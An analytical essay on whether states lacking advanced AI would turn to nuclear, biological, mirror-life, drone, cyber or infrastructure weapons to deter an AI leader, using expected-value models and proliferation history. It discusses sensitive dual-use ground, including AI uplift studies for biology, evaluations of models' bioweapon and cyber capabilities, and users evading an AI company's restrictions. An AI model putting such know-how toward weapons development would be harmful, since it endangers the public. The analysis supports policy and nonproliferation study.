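The answer is most sensitive to *q*, the chance of attack, and a rise of three percentage points is enough to reverse it. If a weapon is already cheap, reducing its cost further matters much less than whether the leader would tolerate the programme. The state could accept a 4.9% chance of attack if the programme cost $22 billion, and this would rise only to 6% if it cost nothing.

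Cost matters again if only an expensive force would work. A force like Britain's might raise *r* to 90%, making it worth $216 billion to the state in the example, but the force and the risk of attack together would cost about $250 billion. A state with ten times the output could easily afford the same force. The states with the fewest other protections are therefore often the least able to buy a reliable deterrent.

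The rule becomes simpler if an attack on the programme would also cost the state its sovereignty. *D* is then equal to *V*, and when *V* is very large the programme's price drops out. The state should arm only if

*a* · *b* · *r* > *q*.

With the same numbers, the chance of provoking an attack must be below 3%. Even a government that would accept any sacrifice to survive has to consider whether the weapon would prevent more conquests than it would provoke.

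### How uncertain the inputs are

None of these probabilities is known. Suppose one state has a 40% chance of developing superintelligence alone, and would then have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. In that case, *a* is 20%. A sceptic might replace the 50% with 5%, which would make *a* 2% and the weapon in the example not worth having. An outside government would struggle to choose between these estimates. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that satellite images can show the size of a data centre but not the capabilities of the AI inside it.

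The value of *r* is just as contested. Winter-Levy and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that states have long struggled to impose their political preferences fully on nuclear-armed rivals, which would support a high *r*. Choussat's view that deterrents only buy time supports a lower *r* if the state needs lasting protection. A weapon that is not ready before the leader gains its advantage has an *r* of almost zero.

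AI might also change *q*. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* models a race between technologies that help states develop nuclear weapons and those that help others detect them. In the model, rapid AI progress makes it harder to predict whether others would detect a programme. This could lower *q* by letting a programme stay secret, or raise it by making the leader more willing to act on suspicion. A state without leading AI should be wary of relying on secrecy, since the leader would probably have the best detection tools.

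### What strengthens or weakens the incentive

A state with no strong ally has the clearest motive to acquire asymmetric weapons. Katzke and Futerman quote a warning that states not allied with whoever deploys advanced AI could see it as a threat to their existence. An ally that is reliable and independent of the state leading in AI can offer some of the same protection as a weapon, often with less risk of provoking an attack. A state that acquires such a weapon could also lose an ally it already has.

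Open hostility from the leader also strengthens the motive. In the example, raising *b* from 30% to 60% doubles the weapon's value and lets the state tolerate an 11% chance of attack. But a hostile leader is also more likely to attack the programme while the state is acquiring the weapon, so *q* may rise with *b*.

A state has less incentive to turn to asymmetric weapons if it can get capable AI on acceptable terms, because access gives it more bargaining power and reduces the threat it faces. The incentive is also weaker if the government doubts the leader's advantage, especially if it expects the leader's rivals to catch up. Having no quarrel with the leader weakens the incentive too, and may be enough to make such a weapon not worth acquiring for most states outside the supply chain.

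A government's interest in asymmetric weapons also depends on whether it expects people to remain in control of superintelligence. If it does, the main danger is domination by the leading state, and threatening retaliation might help. If it expects the leading state to lose control, a weapon aimed at that state offers little protection, because threats to cities or officials might not deter an AI that no government controls. A government with that fear has more reason to stop anyone from building superintelligence than to prepare to retaliate against whoever builds it first.

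## Which weapons could it turn to, and does AI make them cheaper?

AI probably makes some asymmetric weapons much cheaper and hardly changes the cost of others. It helps most where skilled people are scarce, as in cyberattack and biology, and least with nuclear weapons, which need material that only large, conspicuous plants can produce. But the weapons whose cost AI cuts most are poor substitutes for nuclear ones, since they are generally harder to control or less certain to work.

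### Fissile material and expertise

Every nuclear weapon contains fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The plants that produce it are expensive and take years to build, and inspectors or satellites can often detect them. Better technical advice does not remove the need for these plants. The equipment for biological weapons and cyberattacks costs far less, and the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled people.

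Suppose that expertise makes up a share *s* of a weapon's cost and that AI makes expertise *k* times cheaper. The new cost, as a fraction of the old one, is

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*.

In one hypothetical case, expertise is 20% of a weapon's cost. If expertise became ten times cheaper, the weapon would still cost 82% of its old price, and even free expertise could not bring it below 80%. In another hypothetical case, where expertise is 80% of the cost, the same tenfold drop would bring the weapon down to 28% of its old price.

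Most governments can already hire or train some experts, so they gain from AI differently from a lone beginner. A state that has ten good specialists and needs a hundred might gain a great deal, while a state with none might gain less because nobody there could tell good answers from bad ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Experts in neighbouring fields might use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

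### Does cheap AI spread weapons by default?

Choussat argues that AI makes these weapons cheaper unless governments intervene early. This can happen even if AI companies don't aim at weapons, because some of the skills that make a model useful for medicine or for testing computer security are also needed in a weapons programme. As algorithms improve, training a model with a given level of skill takes less computing power, so more states and groups can afford to train one. Others will steal, buy or download one. Choussat compares this to cryptography, which governments once controlled as a strategic technology and which spread everywhere when computing became cheap.

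The price of training AI could fall quickly. If the efficiency of AI software triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $12 million in four years. A state that can't build today's leading AI could then afford to reproduce it. Most states wouldn't need to, because they could download an open model.

This argument gives stronger reason to expect cheaper AI than cheaper weapons. Even if AI makes advice cheap, a weapons programme must still pay for materials, testing and a way to reach its target. Other countries would also get cheaper AI, and could use it to detect weapons programmes, develop medicines and repair software.

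Choussat's main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had plenty of money in the 1990s but failed in its attempts at biological weapons because its members misunderstood what they were working with. Good advice might have prevented some of their mistakes. A government with experienced scientists would be less likely to make them, so the example supports the fear of terrorism better than the fear of new state programmes.

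### Nuclear weapons and the risk of detection

AI may affect nuclear proliferation less by making weapons cheaper than by changing how easily a state can hide its program. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, David Allison and Stephen Herzog give concealment a starting score of 20 and detection a score of 50, because detectors now have the advantage. In their model, the chance of discovery falls as concealment catches up, but never drops below 10%.

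Concealment improves smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, which represents the limits that materials and physics impose even on a state with superb AI. Detection improves in jumps, because governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis. Allison and Herzog compare three speeds of progress in the technologies that help proliferators. Capability initially doubles about every three years in the slowest case and every seven months in the fastest. They also test the effect of large, early investments in detection.

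The table converts their results into the chance that at least one secret programme escapes discovery over ten years. The last two columns assume that more states attempt such a programme once concealment is far ahead of detection.

| Initial doubling time | Ordinary detection | Large early investment | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Large early investment, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
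| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Investing in detection works very well if progress is slow but hardly at all if it is very fast. In the fastest case, Allison and Herzog expect it would help more to control the enabling technologies or reduce states' reasons to want nuclear weapons.

The percentages depend heavily on the assumed number of attempts. Allison and Herzog suppose that about ten technically advanced states without nuclear weapons each have a 0.5% chance of starting a secret programme in any year, which averages half an attempt per decade. Because each attempt has at least a 10% chance of discovery, the average number of undetected attempts cannot exceed 0.45, and the fastest case produces 0.40. Most attempts in that case go undetected, and the risk stays at 33% only because few states try.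 If weak detection leads more states to try, the average rises to 1.44.

Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to organise thinking about the problem, not as a prediction. Its most doubtful assumption is that advances in AI lead to better concealment at about the same pace. If plants that produce fissile material remain easy to spot, concealment could stop improving well before it reaches the model's ceiling. Allison and Herzog also cite a sceptic, Montgomery, who argues that states may struggle to adopt new technologies in their nuclear programmes, as they have before.

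The ten states in the model already know how to produce nuclear fuel, so AI would matter to them mainly if it changed their chance of being caught. A poorer state would have to build the industry first. Either kind of state could be attacked if it were caught, as Iran was in 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities.

### Biological weapons: what AI adds for beginners

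The best experiment on laboratory work so far found that AI gave beginners little benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled a demanding virology procedure.

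Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success, had no effect or increased it substantially.

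The tasks were also harder than expected. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that those models didn't have a large effect, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

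Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some practical skills are easier to learn by watching. But a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND, summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Participants may have lacked the knowledge to notice these errors. Better models could correct them even if users' manual skills didn't improve.

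AI has helped beginners much more with computer work than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a 2026 study with eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. This difference suggests that AI would remove some obstacles for an inexperienced group but leave the practical ones mostly in place, at least until laboratories become more automated.

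None of this is strong evidence about a government programme. A state can hire people who already have the practical skills and give them years instead of eight weeks. AI would be useful to them if it sped up their research or covered a speciality they lacked, and testing whether it can teach a student to use a laboratory doesn't measure that.

### Biological weapons: what AI adds for experts

AI companies have begun to measure how much their models help trained people make weapons, though outsiders can check little of this work. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In June 2026 it concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, and said its judgement on whether the model had reached CB-2 was much less clear than for previous models. In July it judged that Claude Opus 5 had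 reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also treats a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as having CB-1 capabilities, according to its public summary of its tests.

Anthropic has since changed its threshold for new weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic says its models may give significant help without meeting the new threshold. The new threshold is a reasonable test of whether AI could replace a specialist whom a terrorist group could never recruit. But a state that already employs such specialists needs only the help, so the old wording described the danger from states better.

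OpenAI also tests GPT-6.2 on skills beyond what a beginner could learn. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. Another test measures whether it can invent new methods in computational biology, and a third measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can carry out alone. These abilities could help a trained team choose better experiments and waste less time, although success in a simulation does not guarantee success in a laboratory.

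Some users are already trying to get such help. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several accounts whose work could support biological weapons, McPhillips reported for CNN. The company identified about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days, and described cases in which users had evaded its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Such research may not be part of a weapons programme. A government that wanted secrecy would have good reason to use open models rather than an American company's servers, even if those models were somewhat worse.

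Biological weapons would be a poor choice for a frightened government, even with expert help from AI. A contagious disease can spread to the country that released it and to its allies. Its effects are slow and hard to predict, which makes it difficult to threaten limited harm. International law bans these weapons, so a state that admitted having them to deter the leading AI state would turn many other governments against it.

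### Mirror life

Choussat suggests that a rogue government might invest in mirror life as the ultimate fail-deadly deterrent, especially if it could not obtain more selective weapons. Mirror life, which does not exist today, would consist of organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) explains that DNA is normally right-handed and proteins are left-handed, and that a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems, natural predators and most medicines depend on the usual forms, so a mirror bacterium might spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it.

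In December 2024, a group of scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed that they were safe. The group, which had 38 members according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, recommended that governments prohibit research aimed at creating them and that funders refuse to pay for it. A 299-page technical report accompanied the warning. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of the scientists had seen mirror organisms as a long-term aim of their field but changed their minds after studying the risks.

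The warning has led to further work on prevention. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that progress could enable a wider range of people to attempt mirror life. RAND's strategy, published in July, aims to stop anyone from creating it. Specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss the risks and possible rules. The proposals include screening orders for synthetic genetic material. Most would still allow research on individual mirror molecules, which could lead to longer-lasting medicines.

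Ireland reports that no research group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism, and that experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years. Nobody can be sure how dangerous one would be. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, on the news site KZ24, reports that British scientific advisers say reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also interfere with some of the ways it infects cells. This uncertainty is not reassuring, because an experiment to resolve it could itself cause the disaster.

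Mirror life has obvious defects as a deterrent, and Choussat accepts that most governments would have no practical use for something so destructive. It would threaten the owner's population as much as the AI leader's, and possibly more, because a leader with superintelligence could be the first to develop treatments. It would also endanger every other country, so a programme could unite even rival states against its owner. The weapon would probably arrive too late if the leader gained a decisive advantage within the next decade. These defects make a state programme unlikely, but there is still a case for prevention because a single reckless government could cause a catastrophe.

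### Mass drones

Drones are the clearest example of a cheap weapon that has forced a stronger or richer opponent to spend heavily. The long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukraine cost roughly $20,000 to $50,000 each, according to public estimates, while an interceptor for the American Patriot air defence system costs about $4 million. At $30,000 per drone, the interceptor costs about 130 times as much as the drone, so nobody could afford to shoot down thousands of drones with Patriots.

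The attacker's cost per successful strike also depends on how many drones get through. If a $30,000 drone has a 20% chance of reaching its target, each success costs $150,000. If better software doubled that chance without changing the drone's price, each success would cost $75,000. Choussat recalls that only about a fifth of Russia's drones were getting through when its attacks disabled around a third of Ukraine's electricity grid in a week, although missiles did part of the damage.

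Defenders can also adapt. Ukraine now uses small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each, and when they work, the defence costs less than the attack. The ratio of 130 to 1 applies when a defender has only expensive interceptors available.

States need very little computing power to benefit from AI in this class of weapon. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, report that Ukraine's military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, running on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than one of Nvidia's high-end data centre chips. Controls on advanced chips would therefore do little to stop a state from building such weapons. AI might also replace some skilled pilots, although states would still have to manufacture the drones.

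Distance is a bigger problem, because cheap drones cannot normally cross an ocean. They could threaten the leader's nearby bases, ships and allies, but not most of its cities. They would also make an invasion more expensive, which might be enough for a small state. But the leader would have drones too, and could make far more of them because it would have more factories.

### Cyberattack

Cyberattack has almost the opposite strengths, since it can reach a distant country, needs no factories and is fairly easy to prepare in secret. Its main cost is skilled labour, so AI could make it much cheaper. A state with a few capable security specialists could use AI to search much more software for flaws than those specialists could alone. It could get some of this help without access to the newest system, since less capable models could also find the flaws that led to the cut-off of June 2026.

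The leader can also use AI to find and repair the flaws that the weaker state would exploit. In Anthropic's own tests in June 2026, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploiting software flaws. A leader that kept its best model private could give its defenders much better tools than an outsider could buy. Open models already trail by months in cyber capabilities, and that lag could matter more if progress accelerated.

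In cyberattacks, AI would mainly help novices do what experts can already do. A state would gain scale and speed, but so would the leader's defenders, so cheaper attacks would not necessarily do more damage. A state can also lose access to a foreign network overnight when someone fixes a flaw, and it may lose that access if it reveals it to prove its threat. Cyberattacks therefore seem better suited to spying and harassment than to a threat that must remain reliable for years.

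### Satellites, cables and data centres

A weaker state could also target the equipment the leader's AI depends on. At Stargate's budgeted rate, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, so damaging one could cost the leader far more than it cost the attacker. Unlike a threat to cities, such an attack might directly reduce the leader's advantage.

Destroying one data centre might set the leader back only temporarily. It would reduce the computing power available to run a model, but the owner could keep copies of the model elsewhere. Most of the leader's large sites would also probably be on its own territory, where few weak states could reach them.

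Satellites and undersea cables are more exposed, but attacking them can harm the attacker too. Debris in orbit endangers every country's satellites, and many poorer states rely on a few cables, while a superpower has more alternatives. AI may help attackers plan, but it does little to make rockets or ships cheaper.

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a 2026 study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, treats nuclear weapons as a possible countermeasure to military AI, because a nuclear explosion can produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics. The researchers interviewed experts, held a workshop and wrote scenarios, and concluded that military AI does not make the use of nuclear weapons more likely. They think escalation depends on the target, the damage and the number of casualties, and hardly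 at all on whether a weapon uses AI.

Workshop participants considered how to respond to an imagined attack by swarms of AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They judged a nuclear electromagnetic pulse highly escalatory and politically unacceptable for NATO to use over its own territory.

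That result is more reassuring about NATO, which has strong conventional forces and many other ways to respond, than about a state that fears for its survival and might have few. The study includes a less likely scenario in which an adversary comes to see nuclear pulses as a legitimate answer to AI-enabled forces. A state would still need a nuclear weapon to produce one, so this method doesn't avoid the shortage of fissile material.

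### How the five classes compare

The ratings in the table are rough judgements, and a state's geography, industry and existing forces could change several of them. The nuclear cost comes from the earlier estimate for an arsenal like North Korea's.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Mass drones | Cyberattack | Attacks on satellites, cables or data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | At least $13 billion over 20 years, far more for a secure force | Probably much lower than nuclear | About $3 billion for 100,000 drones at $30,000 each | Mainly skilled staff and computing | Low for cables, high for satellites |
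| Time to build | Often a decade or more | Probably years | Months to a few years | Months to years, then constant renewal | Varies widely |
| Ease of hiding | Low | High | Low for a large force | High | Low for weapons that reach orbit, higher for the rest |
| Reach to a distant leader | Good, with long-range missiles or submarines | Uncertain | Poor | Good | Mixed, and poor for data centres on the leader's territory |
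| Controllability | High | Very low if contagious | Fairly high | Moderate | Low if an attack creates debris in orbit |
| Danger to the owner | Attack on the programme, nuclear retaliation | Disease at home, near-universal hostility | Conventional retaliation | Retaliation, possible spread to its own networks | Retaliation, loss of shared services |
| Likely effect of AI on cost | Small, though it may affect secrecy | Possibly large, with little evidence on experts | Moderate | Large, but it helps defenders too | Small for physical attacks |

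## How have weaker states responded to overwhelming military superiority?

Some governments have sought nuclear weapons because they feared a stronger state, but the weakest and most isolated of them have failed to get any. Of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons, only the Soviet Union, China and North Korea did so mainly out of fear of the United States. All three had large armies or a powerful ally, so attacking them would have been dangerous even before their weapons were ready.

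### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it used this advantage cautiously. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology, and Congress passed a law against sharing that technology with other states. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning. The monopoly did not give the United States control over Soviet policy. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and backed the communists who took power in Czechoslovakia.

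Some senior American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb (Debs and Monteiro, *Nuclear Politics*, 2016). President Truman did not attack, probably for several reasons. Declassified figures show that the United States had only nine nuclear weapons in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Even 50 might not have defeated so large a country, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. The American public had also just come through a world war. And the government thought it had more time than it did. In September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first test.

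Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin reportedly told the leaders of the Soviet nuclear project that "the balance has been destroyed" and asked for a bomb in the shortest possible time. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, calls this request a textbook example of a state responding to a threat. Soviet scientists now knew that a bomb would work, and spies gave them details of an American design.

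The American nuclear monopoly was never a decisive strategic advantage, because the United States could neither impose its will on its main rival nor keep its lead. The Soviet Union responded by building the same weapon rather than an asymmetric one, which only a state with a large industry and many scientists could do. Its response is therefore a better guide to how China might respond to an American lead in AI than to what a state without an AI supply chain would do. Smaller states are a closer comparison for states without that supply chain.

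### Who armed and who did not

The table gives the main threat each government faced, what it chose and what happened afterwards.

| State | Main threat | Choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Hostile Arab neighbours | Built weapons despite American pressure | Has had them since the late 1960s |
| Pakistan | India, which defeated it in 1971 and tested a nuclear device in 1974 | Built weapons | Tested them in 1998 |
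| North Korea | The United States and South Korea | Built weapons despite sanctions and negotiations | First test in 2006, no attack |
| Iraq | Iran and Israel, later the United States | Ran a secret programme | Israel bombed a reactor in 1981, the programme ended after the 1991 war, and the United States invaded in 2003 |
| Libya | The United States and Israel | Sought weapons, then traded the programme for better relations in 2003 | Rebels with NATO air support overthrew the government in 2011 |
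| Syria | Israel | Secretly built a reactor, according to American intelligence | Israel bombed it in 2007 |
| South Korea | North Korea, and a possible American withdrawal | Began a programme in the 1970s, then stopped under American pressure | Kept its American alliance |
| Taiwan | China, and weakening American support | Began a programme, then stopped under American pressure | Remains non-nuclear, with no formal guarantee |
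| Ukraine | Russia | Gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory by 1996 | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded in 2022 |
| South Africa | Soviet-backed forces in the region | Built six weapons, then destroyed them in 1991 | No attack |
| Iran | Iraq, later Israel and the United States | Came close to being able to build a weapon | Israel and the United States bombed it in 2025 and 2026 |

Israel and Pakistan developed nuclear weapons to counter regional rivals, not the world's leading military power. Both also had working relations with the United States, which disliked their nuclear programmes but had other reasons to support the two countries. During the 1980s, for example, it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. A state that armed against the country leading in AI could not expect that country to be as tolerant.

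Pakistan's case supports the idea that governments compare nuclear weapons with other forms of protection. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said in 1974 that if Pakistan were satisfied with its conventional arms, it would not risk its economy on a nuclear programme.

### The years before the weapon is ready

According to Debs and Monteiro, a state builds nuclear weapons only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. It is willing if the weapons would improve its security by more than they cost. It has the opportunity if its enemies would lose more by attacking the programme than by letting it succeed.

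Military weakness makes a state more willing to build a nuclear weapon, because the weapon would add more to its security. But weakness also gives the state less opportunity to build one, because its enemies can attack it more easily. A fully reliable ally removes the need for a weapon, while a less reliable one may discourage an attack without removing that need.

Debs and Monteiro test this argument against the history of more than two dozen states that had military nuclear programmes, and study sixteen countries in detail. They find that every state that acquired the bomb saw itself as under serious threat. Each also either was strong compared with its enemies or had a powerful ally that did not protect all its interests. They find no case of a relatively weak state acquiring the bomb without a nuclear ally committed to retaliating if its programme was attacked.

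North Korea is the hardest case for this theory. It was poor and isolated, and the United States came close to war with it in 1994. Vipin Narang and Nicholas Miller have written that, by most academic theories, North Korea "was never supposed to get the bomb" (cited in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*). Debs and Monteiro classify it as a state with a loose ally, China. North Korea's artillery, which could hit the South Korean capital, may have mattered just as much. A scholar who already knows that a state succeeded can usually find something that protected it, so the finding is less precise than it sounds. But North Korea clearly had some means of doing serious harm in response to an attack long before it had a nuclear weapon.

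This history also gives a rough estimate of *q*, the chance that a weapons programme provokes an attack. Since 1945, other states have bombed the nuclear facilities of Iraq, Syria and Iran before any of the three had a weapon. Those three are about 12% of the roughly 25 states that have had programmes. In the invented example given earlier, arming was a bad choice if *q* was above about 5%. The chance is far higher for a state that is in open conflict with the United States or Israel and has no ally ready to fight for it. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all fit that description, and all but Libya, which gave up its programme, had their nuclear facilities bombed.

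The damage varied enormously, though. Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each destroyed a reactor and left the government in place. The example assumed that an attack would do damage worth half of the state's sovereignty, which is far more than Syria lost. The 2003 invasion toppled Iraq's government, even though Iraq had ended its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes about a decade earlier. Debs and Monteiro warn that a state with overwhelming power may attack on weak evidence because it expects to lose little by attacking. If AI reduced the leading state's expected losses from war, the same could happen to governments that had no weapons programme.

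### Iran

Iran shows how dangerous it can be to come close to building a nuclear weapon without having one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, while Iran says its nuclear work has always been peaceful. The agency calculated that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% normally used in weapons. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to make them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

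Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a 12-day war in June 2025. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that European governments had UN sanctions restored. A third round of American-Iranian talks in 2026 ended on 26 February without a deal. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again, and the first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Both attackers said destroying the nuclear programme was a main aim, according to Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?*

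The attacks did not resolve the dispute over Iran's nuclear program. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. By mid-November inspectors had no access to the damaged sites and did not know where the enriched uranium was. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, had seen no sign of Iran repairing those sites. But JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the agency had never inspected another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and did not know its exact location. Iran said that inspections could not resume while the United States threatened it.

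Iran's case fits Debs and Monteiro's argument, since no ally was willing to fight for Iran and it has not been able to build a weapon openly. The case also fits the fear that attacks make governments want nuclear weapons more. Which effect is stronger will depend on what has happened to the uranium and on decisions Iran's new leaders may not yet have made.

Iran's most useful leverage in the war seems to have come from geography. JNS's *IAEA 'can't provide any information' on Tehran's enriched uranium* reports that by June 2026, talks to end the conflict had focused on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil travels. A state that can disrupt trade a stronger state cares about may already have an asymmetric weapon, without a long and visible nuclear programme. But few states border such a passage.

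### Motives other than fear

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that governments also build nuclear weapons for reasons unrelated to foreign threats. He compares three models. In the security model, a state builds weapons because it fears an enemy. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers or politicians promote them for their own advantage. In the norms model, a government's choice depends on what it thinks a modern, respected state should do.

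India is Sagan's main example of domestic politics as a motive for seeking nuclear weapons. China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, two years after it fought a war with India. A frightened Indian government could have responded with a crash programme and had a weapon by the mid-to-late 1960s, but India did not test a device until 1974. In the meantime, its leaders and nuclear scientists argued about whether to build one. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the test on the advice of a small circle of advisers and scientists, and her defence minister learned of the final decision only ten days beforehand. Public support for her rose by a third in the following month. Sagan admits that this does not prove her motive, but a government responding to a military threat would normally consult its military.

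Prestige seems to explain France's nuclear program better than security does. France began secret weapons research in 1954 and funded a prototype in 1955, before the Suez crisis that accounts stressing security often cite. In that crisis, in 1956, American and Soviet pressure forced France to withdraw from Egypt. Seven other European states, including West Germany, Italy and Sweden, were able to build nuclear weapons and faced a similar Soviet threat, but did not build any.

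Norms can also discourage states from having nuclear weapons. Support among Ukrainians for keeping the Soviet weapons rose from 18% in May 1992 to as much as 45% in the summer of 1993, yet parliament voted overwhelmingly in 1994 to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state. Sagan thinks the treaty helped because, under it, a nuclear Ukraine would have been grouped with Iraq and North Korea rather than with France. American money and economic pressure also mattered, and Ukraine never had full control over the weapons. After Russia's invasions, another government might find Ukraine's example much less attractive.

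The evidence from South Africa is also mixed. President F. W. de Klerk said the nuclear programme was a response to the Soviet threat, especially after Cuban troops arrived in Angola in 1975. But preliminary research had begun in 1971, and the first device was too large for an aircraft to carry, which suggests that the early work had no military purpose. In September 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell, de Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the weapons. Sagan suspects that de Klerk's government did not want the African National Congress to inherit them.

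Sagan accepts that the security model explains the largest number of cases. *Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation*, a response to his article, finds that security concerns also shape domestic politics and norms. The evidence suggests that a serious threat is usually necessary for a nuclear weapons programme but rarely enough. An AI lead could therefore frighten many governments yet produce few weapons programmes. A programme would be most likely where scientists or officers already wanted one and could use the new fear to win support for it.

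### A poor man's atomic bomb?

States that cannot get nuclear weapons might turn to chemical and biological weapons as a cheaper substitute. Horowitz and Narang (2014) tested this idea in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, using data on which states had sought or possessed each kind of weapon over time. They found that states seeking one kind tended to seek the others too, but that states became less interested in chemical and biological weapons after acquiring nuclear ones.

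States tended to seek several kinds of weapons at once, because a government frightened enough to want one often wanted them all. This counts against the idea that they simply chose between cheap and expensive weapons. But states also tended to lose interest in the cheaper weapons after acquiring nuclear weapons, which gives the idea some support because it suggests that the cheaper weapons had been serving a similar purpose.

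Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, disputes the data behind these results. He says the dataset inflates the threat, and he offers a new one covering 1946 to 2010. In Libya, for example, outsiders had suspected a biological weapons programme for years, but inspectors found that it did not exist. If a dataset counts suspicions as programmes, hostile and isolated states will appear to seek these weapons more often than they do, because foreign governments suspect them most.

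The broader trend also counts against the idea that military superiority pushes weaker states toward asymmetric weapons. After the Cold War, when American military superiority was at its greatest, the number of states with chemical or biological weapons fell to its lowest level since the First World War. The treaty banning chemical weapons took effect in 1997, and within ten years nearly every state had joined, including most weak states, even though chemical weapons are cheap.

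States under direct attack may be exceptions. In November 2026 CNN reported American intelligence that Iran was considering using chemical weapons, or a bomb that scatters radioactive material, to attack senior officials in Washington. American officials disagreed about whether Iran could do this or intended to, and Iran called the claim baseless. The report is too uncertain to count as a case of a weaker state turning to such weapons.

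### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine states have them today, and North Korea was the last to acquire them. In 1996 Sagan cited an estimate that about thirty states had the industry and expertise to build nuclear weapons quickly, so most of the states that could have built them did not.

Kennedy's warning was closer to the number of states that tried to get nuclear weapons. Besides the ten that built them, more than a dozen others have at some point had nuclear programmes with a military side. Some lost interest when the danger passed, but others stopped because an ally threatened to abandon them or an enemy might have attacked. Debs and Monteiro attribute much of the low number of nuclear states to persistent American pressure. That low number is therefore good evidence that nuclear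 weapons need not spread quickly, but weaker evidence that frightened governments do not want them.

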